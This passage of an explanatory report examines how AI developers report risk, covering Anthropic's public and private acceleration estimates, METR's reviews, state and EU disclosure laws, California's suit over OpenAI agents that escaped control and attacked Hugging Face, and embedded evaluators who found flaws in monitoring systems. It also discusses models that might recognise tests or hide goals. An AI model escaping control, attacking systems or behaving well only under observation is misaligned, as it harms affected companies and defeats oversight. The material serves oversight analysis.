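Several moderate reassurances can add up to a strong one if they don't share a flaw. The first and last both depend largely on observing how models behave, so both could mislead in the same direction if models can recognise a test and behave well during it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that its models are better at covert action than it believes. It gives no common scale for converting "somewhat unlikely" into a probability, at least in the wording of the claims.

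Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the risk assessment, and included that review. The review may catch errors of logic, but it can't independently check whether Claude has hidden goals, because a model with hidden goals would have a reason to approve the assessment.

An outside review of this section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came in October. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the argument but not the records behind it. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but cut nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after receiving the company's comments. METR expects different terms for later work.

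In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic conceded a version of his objections in several places but left its conclusions unchanged. DeepMind had done something similar with the doubts in its safety case. Mowshowitz also points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, was allowed to request an outside review of the report but had not. METR's reviews came from arrangements with the company.

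### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most revealing part of the August report concerns what METR calls an early-warning threshold, which Anthropic set for itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

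In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this wording with the private version that Anthropic gave METR. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

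Anthropic's public statement is consistent with its private central estimate, so it is not false. But the company left out how close that estimate was to a factor of two, and that it could not confidently say whether the true factor was above or below two. A reader of the public report might reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

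In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

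Of all the cases so far, this is the closest to the engineer who believes 6% and reports 3%. Outsiders can rarely compare what an organisation thinks with what it publishes, but here METR could. The private version isn't a perfect record of what Anthropic believed, since the company knew METR would read it. That probably makes the comparison more informative, because Anthropic stated its doubts to an informed audience that could check its figures and gave only the more reassuring half of the same judgment to an audience that couldn't.

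### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR also spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

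Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own index, which is modelled on the Epoch Capabilities Index and combines scores from many tests into a single number. METR compared how quickly that number rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

| Estimate | Times faster | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 | Anthropic's judgment of how much AI speeds up its research |
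| Anthropic's private report, August | Just under 2, plausibly more | The same judgment, with its uncertainty |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 | One of Anthropic's leading indicators |
| METR's trend in test scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 |
| METR's overall judgment, October | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) | Test scores, interviews, surveys and redacted data |

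Although these figures look alike, the 1.9 should not be used to show that the August report was wrong, because it includes unreleased models that Anthropic finished after the period the report covers. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic completed training of Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. The August report covered Model 2 but could not have covered the other two. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump, but the internal models make that much harder to argue.

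The estimate also depends heavily on method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The registered heart trials showed how much freedom such a choice can give researchers. METR at least reported the range, so readers can see that 1.9 is not the only defensible estimate.

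METR is more confident in ruling out training compute as a cause of the acceleration. Developers usually get better models by using more computing power in training, but the growth in Anthropic's training compute had not sped up. METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

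Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported far larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, they said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even if they are right about their own tasks, the company isn't producing better models 12 times as fast. Some of their time goes to work that AI speeds up less, and some of the extra output may not matter much. METR found the answers hard to interpret. Such answers are a good reason to be wary of any risk argument based mainly on what employees say about AI's abilities, whether the answers are reassuring, as in February, or dramatic.

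### Whether the line was crossed

*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post about the August report, quotes Anthropic's definition of the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". This definition leaves at least two questions open, so the threshold is harder to apply than a simple factor of two.

One question is whether to count all of the acceleration or only the part that AI causes. If progress is exactly twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

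The other adjustment concerns the baseline. For its overall judgment, METR uses the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI. If that help made progress 10% faster, then twice the rate of that period is 2.2 times the rate without AI. The two adjustments have opposite effects, so an honest analyst could arrive at a factor above or below two.

Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its February report, which makes its statements harder to compare over time. A vague or shifting standard makes self-serving bias easier, but people can also sincerely disagree about whether it has been met. Even METR's staff have described this differently. METR wrote in its review that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' assessment, thought by November that Anthropic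 seemed to have crossed it already. She based this on the assessment and Anthropic's policy, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

Vagueness is a weaker explanation for how Anthropic resolved the doubt. When its tests of Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. In August 2026, it privately considered it plausible that AI had more than doubled the company's pace of research, but publicly reported that this had not happened yet. Under the earlier standard, plausibly crossing the threshold would have counted as crossing it.

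### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

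Some of the gaps arose earlier, because METR could not ask about particularly sensitive topics in its interviews and Anthropic declined to provide information in a few cases. METR nevertheless called its access unprecedented. This greater access gave METR better evidence but made it harder for the public to check METR's interpretation of it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

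The second reason is serious, because if AI is already doubling the pace of research at one company, a description of how could be very valuable to others. But the commercial reason supports the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular one. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for the investigation to happen. He endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. That would at least keep the information from rivals without keeping it from everyone.

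In his reply, McCandlish did not address METR's finding that the August report had understated the acceleration. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy, along with new safety and security measures.

### How much of this is self-serving bias?

The February survey is the best evidence of self-serving bias. Anthropic offered answer options too coarse to reveal moderate concern, followed up only with the employees whose answers were unwelcome, and counted a missing answer as reassuring. In August it omitted a doubt that would have made its position look worse. All four choices made the risk look lower, which would have a one in sixteen chance of happening if mistakes were independent and equally likely to fall either way.

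That calculation overstates the case, however. Three of the four choices come from the same survey and perhaps from the same few people. METR's reviewers, like DeepMind's, were looking for faults. And Anthropic's mistakes did not always favour it for long, since Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its classifiers and raised its rating for misalignment.

Carelessness could explain the miscounted answer, and also the overly broad answer options, which are common in surveys designed in a hurry. It explains the one-sided follow-up less well, because somebody had to decide which employees to ask again. Even so, the bias need not have been deliberate. Someone who was sure that Opus 4.6 could not automate research would naturally have assumed that the five employees who seemed to disagree had misunderstood the question, and would have had no reason to suspect that the other 11 had.

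Secrecy explains most of the redactions in November, but not the wording in August. "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" reveals nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. The sentence is now public, and Anthropic apparently did not think it too sensitive for METR to reveal. A 186-page report also had room for it.

Anthropic's incentives are harder to interpret than usual. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever, and investors might have welcomed the news that AI had doubled its pace of research. In September, the company also publicized figures on how much of its research AI was doing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude could complete most of a task with human oversight in 26% of the AI research work that Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1%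 in February. So Anthropic was not generally hiding the acceleration, but it avoided saying that it might have passed the point by which it had promised stronger protections. If self-serving bias contributed to the August wording, the bias more likely came from that promise than from a wish to make the models look weak.

METR may also be wrong about the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team had some internal disagreements. METR acknowledged that its finding might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, not to the messier work that makes up much of research. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look faster. METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the 11 weeks as it received more detailed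 information, so a few more weeks might have changed it again.

Most of METR's evidence also came from Anthropic. The company supplied the index and the test scores, and the two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR could check Anthropic's reasoning in detail, but if the underlying scores were misleading, METR would probably have been misled too. This verification was weaker than in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges brought their own instruments.

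The comparison between the two August versions still holds, because it does not depend on knowing the true speed-up. It requires only the private report, which already contained both the estimate just below two and the admission that the true figure might be higher. METR does not seem to have changed Anthropic's mind about either, but its access changed what others could find out, though only three months later and with most of the evidence removed.

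METR may have had more influence on what Anthropic measures. In May it criticised the company for considering only full automation and asked for evidence that would give earlier warning. In August Anthropic discussed partial acceleration directly, and in September it published its measure of how much research Claude leads. Both are improvements on asking 16 employees whether the chance was under 50%, though Anthropic might have made them anyway, since its models were improving quickly and its older tests had stopped being useful.

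## Disclosure laws for AI developers

METR could compare Anthropic's private and public reports only because Anthropic let it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish some information about their risk assessments. The European Union has a code of practice with a similar aim. Most of these rules leave developers to assess themselves, so the rules' effect on accuracy depends on who can check the assessments and what happens if they are wrong.

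### What developers must publish

California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws copy much of its wording. The strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

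These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far, if at all, outside evaluators were involved. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a company can meet this requirement by including the information in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model.

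The state laws define catastrophic risk, whereas DeepMind's safety case left "severe harm" undefined. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

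Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York and Illinois exempt these summaries from their freedom-of-information laws. Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The EU's rules give more information to the regulator than to the public. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which supervises them. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

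| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025 |
| Published | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | The same, with a framework "in detail" | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
| Regulator only | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | The same | The same | Full framework and model reports |
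| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the three states, a company faces the same penalty for making a false statement about risk as for breaking a commitment in its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. In the EU, the fine applies to breaches of the AI Act, which include giving the AI Office misleading information. Breaking a promise in the code is not automatically a breach of the Act, because companies may comply with the Act in other ways.

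The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just large enough for the laws to cover. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour, and the EU could fine it up to $300 million. Banks understated their risk even when the penalty could exceed the savings, so a fine this small is unlikely to deter a developer whose launch depends on a reassuring report. A public finding that it had misled people about catastrophic risk might worry it more, especially if it were about to sell shares.

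### False, misleading and merely wrong

All three state laws forbid a developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments to SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

Because of the exception, the ban mainly targets shaded reports and has much less effect on mistaken beliefs, including those caused by self-serving bias. Suppose a company adopts the estimate of the engineer who believes the risk is 6% when it is really 10%. If it publishes 3%, it has shaded its report and cannot claim good faith. If it publishes 6%, it is wrong but sincere, and the law will punish it only if its belief was unreasonable.

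A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe could still be liable if it had poor reasons for that belief. A court might have to decide, for example, whether a survey of 16 employees was a reasonable basis for calling a risk very low. That would be difficult because the field has few settled methods and people tend to find respectable-looking reasons for what they want to believe. But removing the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could be worse. If developers could be fined for honest mistakes, they would have good reason to publish as little as possible or to exaggerate every risk.

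The word "misleading" could also cover a true statement that leaves out an important doubt. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two raises this question. A prosecutor would have to learn of the doubt and then show that it was material, and Anthropic could reply that the sentence matched its central estimate. Developers must keep the unredacted text of documents they publish for five years, but a prosecutor won't find a doubt there if the author left it out.

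Employees may be the best source of evidence that a developer has understated its risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on these risks and who tell the state, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the law. A tester who put the risk at 10% and then read 3% in the published summary could report the discrepancy. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These protections help expose deliberate understatement, but they don't help when employees share the company's mistaken belief.

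### Does the law reward vague promises?

The state laws require a company to follow its own framework, but they don't set the thresholds or the acceptable level of risk. This gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises to stop training within 24 hours if a model passes a particular test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both carry on training for a week, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the first made the more useful promise.

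Developers can also change the commitments in their frameworks without anyone's permission. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which can be after the change has taken effect. A company about to cross one of its own thresholds could therefore redefine the threshold, explain why and remain compliant.

There is no good evidence yet that the laws have led developers to loosen their commitments. Anthropic rewrote its policy within two months of SB 53 taking effect, and OpenAI was rewriting its own by August 2026. But developers also had other reasons to revise their policies, including competition, new capabilities and the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To attribute the changes to the laws, researchers would need to show that developers loosened the commitments that had become enforceable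 more than those that had not.

The rules limit vagueness somewhat. A framework has to cover ten subjects, including internal use and the risk that a model gets around oversight, so a developer can't ignore the difficult ones. California and Illinois ask how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's regulator can also consider additional reporting requirements. The EU code is stricter because it requires measurable risk tiers and a safety margin. A company that signs it must also explain which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasons for accepting a risk. This is a little like asking the students in the lawsuit experiment to list the weaknesses in their own case, although a company writing for its regulator has more reason to choose weaknesses it can answer.

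Supporters of these laws can reply that outsiders can test even a modest promise once it is published. Barrett and colleagues could show that DeepMind's main claim was broader than its evidence because DeepMind had published both. METR could ask whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two because Anthropic had named that number. If a company publishes only vague promises, rivals, journalists and customers can at least see that the promises are vague, but it is less clear that any of them will punish the company. The plants in Portland published alarming figures for years, and apparently no one noticed that the figures were wrong.

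### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

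These allegations closely resemble what SB 53 forbids, but the state isn't suing under SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim, but the state's opening summary of its case doesn't mention SB 53.

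The older laws may be more useful to the state. It is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, but also for court orders to change how OpenAI works and for any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 may also fit the facts poorly. Its ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk, which involves harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and nobody has claimed that the attack on Hugging Face did that much harm. The state would have to argue that OpenAI's statements about monitoring and containment were about managing such a risk.

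The attack also exposes a gap in what developers must publish. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to someone outside the company for a purpose other than development or evaluation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions, so OpenAI would not have had to publish a transparency report on them. It would instead have had to send the regulator its quarterly summary of risks from internal use and perhaps an incident report.

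A developer could lose control of its agents many times and, on a reasonable reading of these laws, have no incident to report. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, or if the catastrophic harm has happened. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments to SB 53 similarly narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

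The California Attorney General's Office counts more than 80 occasions during testing when OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control. The count is based on what OpenAI told investigators, and International Business Times UK notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number became public through the state's lawsuit. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, which Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes as an accusation of stonewalling. If the accusation is true, even an investigator with legal powers can have trouble learning more than a company has published.

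OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

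Whatever the court decides, the suit gives some support to the argument for published commitments, because the state is using OpenAI's assurances against the company. But the state could compare those assurances with what happened only because the agents attacked another company, which noticed the attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the assurances might have gone unchallenged.

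### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Steptoe notes that California's SB 53 does not require third-party audits, although earlier proposals in the state would have.

From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with specialists in the safety of advanced models, and can see the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking or copying. In the final report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must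 publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who knows everything in the report.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law's audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to verification. That is fair, but the auditor verifies only compliance with the law. If a framework promises five tests, the auditor can check that the company ran all five and reported the results. The law doesn't require the auditor to repeat a test, judge whether the five were the right ones or make an independent estimate of the risk. An auditor could approve a developer that has carefully followed a weak framework.

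The audit could go further, because the requirements that the auditor checks include the ban on false and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check this seriously, an auditor would have to compare the published summary with the internal records, and might find the 6% behind the engineer's 3%. But an auditor who reads the law narrowly might only confirm that the company has a procedure for approving public statements.

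The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Illinois forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the audit's findings. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The pressure could be worse than in Gujarat, because the law covers very few companies and losing one as a client would hurt an auditor's business. The law does not assign auditors, pay them from a central fund, make companies change them after a few years or send anyone to recheck their work.

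Brundage and colleagues make a broader case for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They argue that outsiders can't judge whether a developer's safety claims are accurate from published information alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

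The developer with the most to hide can decline a voluntary audit, and outsiders may not infer anything from its refusal. Making audits compulsory would address this problem, but it would also increase demand for auditors in a field with few qualified people. A company that has to pass an audit may also concentrate on producing records that are easy to audit.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, regards outside assessment as a complement to developers' internal work. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a developer's own staff know the model best and can test it throughout training. But the Forum's members also benefit from remaining the main judges of their own models. Brundage also has an interest, because he founded an institute that promotes auditing. The practical disagreement is about what happens when an outside assessor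 and the developer reach different conclusions. Under the Illinois law, the auditor's criticism is published in redacted form, and the developer can still release the model.

### More disclosure or better assessments?

It is hard even to show that these laws have increased disclosure. According to the findings in New York's law, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. At least one document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, responds directly to the new rules, but developers might have published much of the rest anyway.

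The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, provides a rough baseline for companies' openness. Developers scored an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. This edition added new companies and changed some questions, so the drop does not mean that the same companies had become that much more secretive. The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and a later edition with the same questions could show whether disclosure had risen since.

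A higher score would still be weak evidence of accuracy. The index covers matters such as training data and computing power as well as risk, and a company can earn points for disclosing a badly designed test. Even nearly complete disclosures can contain serious errors. The Toxics Release Inventory was 99% complete, but some of its figures were badly wrong. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies' safety practices, focuses more directly on risk. But its graders rely heavily on public documents and on what companies tell them, so they can't easily detect a mistake that the company has missed.

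No published study appears to have measured whether SB 53 or the EU code has made developers' risk assessments more accurate. To find out, researchers could draw a random sample of the checkable claims in developers' published summaries, such as how often a filter stops dangerous requests, and have an independent laboratory repeat the tests. Developers would not know in advance which claims were in the sample. If a developer reports that its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and the laboratory finds 95%, five times as many are getting through as the developer claimed.

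The direction of the errors would matter as much as their size. Careless developers should overstate and understate risk about equally often, while biased ones should mostly understate it. The laboratory would also need the developer's internal records for the same tests. If the developer reported 99% and the laboratory measured 95%, an internal figure of 95% would mean that someone knowingly misreported the result, while an internal figure of 99% would mean that the developer believed its own mistake.

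Researchers could measure the effect of audits in Illinois by retesting developers' claims from 2027, a year before the audits begin, and continuing for several years afterwards. This before-and-after comparison would have some of the same problems as the one for heart trials, because there are so few developers and their models change so quickly. The state could get better evidence by randomly choosing which claims auditors must retest each year, and comparing errors in claims that developers knew were eligible for retesting with errors in claims they knew were exempt. Neither design could check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but a developer that consistently understates measurable risks probably deserves less trust about the risks that can't be measured.

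## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Disclosure laws mostly let outsiders check what a developer has chosen to write down. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its systems, records or staff, and so can also look for what the company left out. Four developers tried something close to this in early 2026.

### The four-company pilot

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. The companies also told METR what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or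 permission, and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale.

The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes in response. But the companies kept a lot of control over the evidence, because each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

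Until a company had approved some of its information for publication, it could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company took part and dropped out.

METR admits that it depends on good relationships with developers and that this affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high threshold for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice if an evaluator treats flattering and unflattering ones alike, but METR describes doing this only with unflattering claims. If it was less strict with flattering ones, it made the same kind of mistake Anthropic made when it followed up only the unwelcome answers in its survey.

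METR's executive summary does not judge how accurate the companies' assurances were, but its attempts to defeat their safeguards are more direct evidence. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities. Each company's monitoring apparently had weaknesses that its own staff had missed and that one or two outsiders could find in three weeks, though the companies may never have claimed that their monitoring was flawless.

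### Two pledges, an accord and a letter

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord's call for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This is much less than Altman promised, because a company could comply by hiring an auditor for one narrow task and sharing only the documents needed for it. CNBC also reported that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

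More than 100 people, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, had already proposed some answers in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to see what a company's own senior risk assessors see and speak to staff one to one. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with employees.

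Under the letter's proposals for independence, AI companies would not own their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. Evaluators would keep editorial control, have direct access to the company's board, and publish their evidence after a limited, time-bound redaction process. They would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue even if their report was unflattering.

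Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which both became evaluators at OpenAI, so the letter partly reflects evaluators' own interests. Still, the Gujarat experiment supports the letter's demand that an assessor's income not depend on pleasing the organisation it assesses.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the agency had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more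 open as the talks went on.

Six METR employees now have desks and laptops at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the design of its models by default, because evaluators may also work for rivals, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it.

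These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest need its permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but receive less information than METR.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and gave each a specific task. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to test whether models could covertly work against their developers. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

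The table draws on the companies' and evaluators' announcements, as quoted or described in the press.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A defined task for each assessor |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo and Transluce can speak to employees OpenAI has approved; unclear for METR and Goodfire |
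| Internal messages | Unclear, although METR has most of the tools that Anthropic's risk teams use | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system, according to a critic |
| Choice of personnel | Anthropic chose METR; unclear whether it approves individuals | OpenAI chose all four and in many cases approves each team member |
| Funding | METR must not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially | METR takes no payment; unclear for the other three |
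| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Veto | None | None over Apollo's conclusions, but limits on what it can publish from conversations with staff |
| Unfavourable findings | METR can publish them | OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable; unclear for the others |

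In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo explains that it can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or an honest mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a good deal of influence over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

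### Altman's promise and OpenAI's reply

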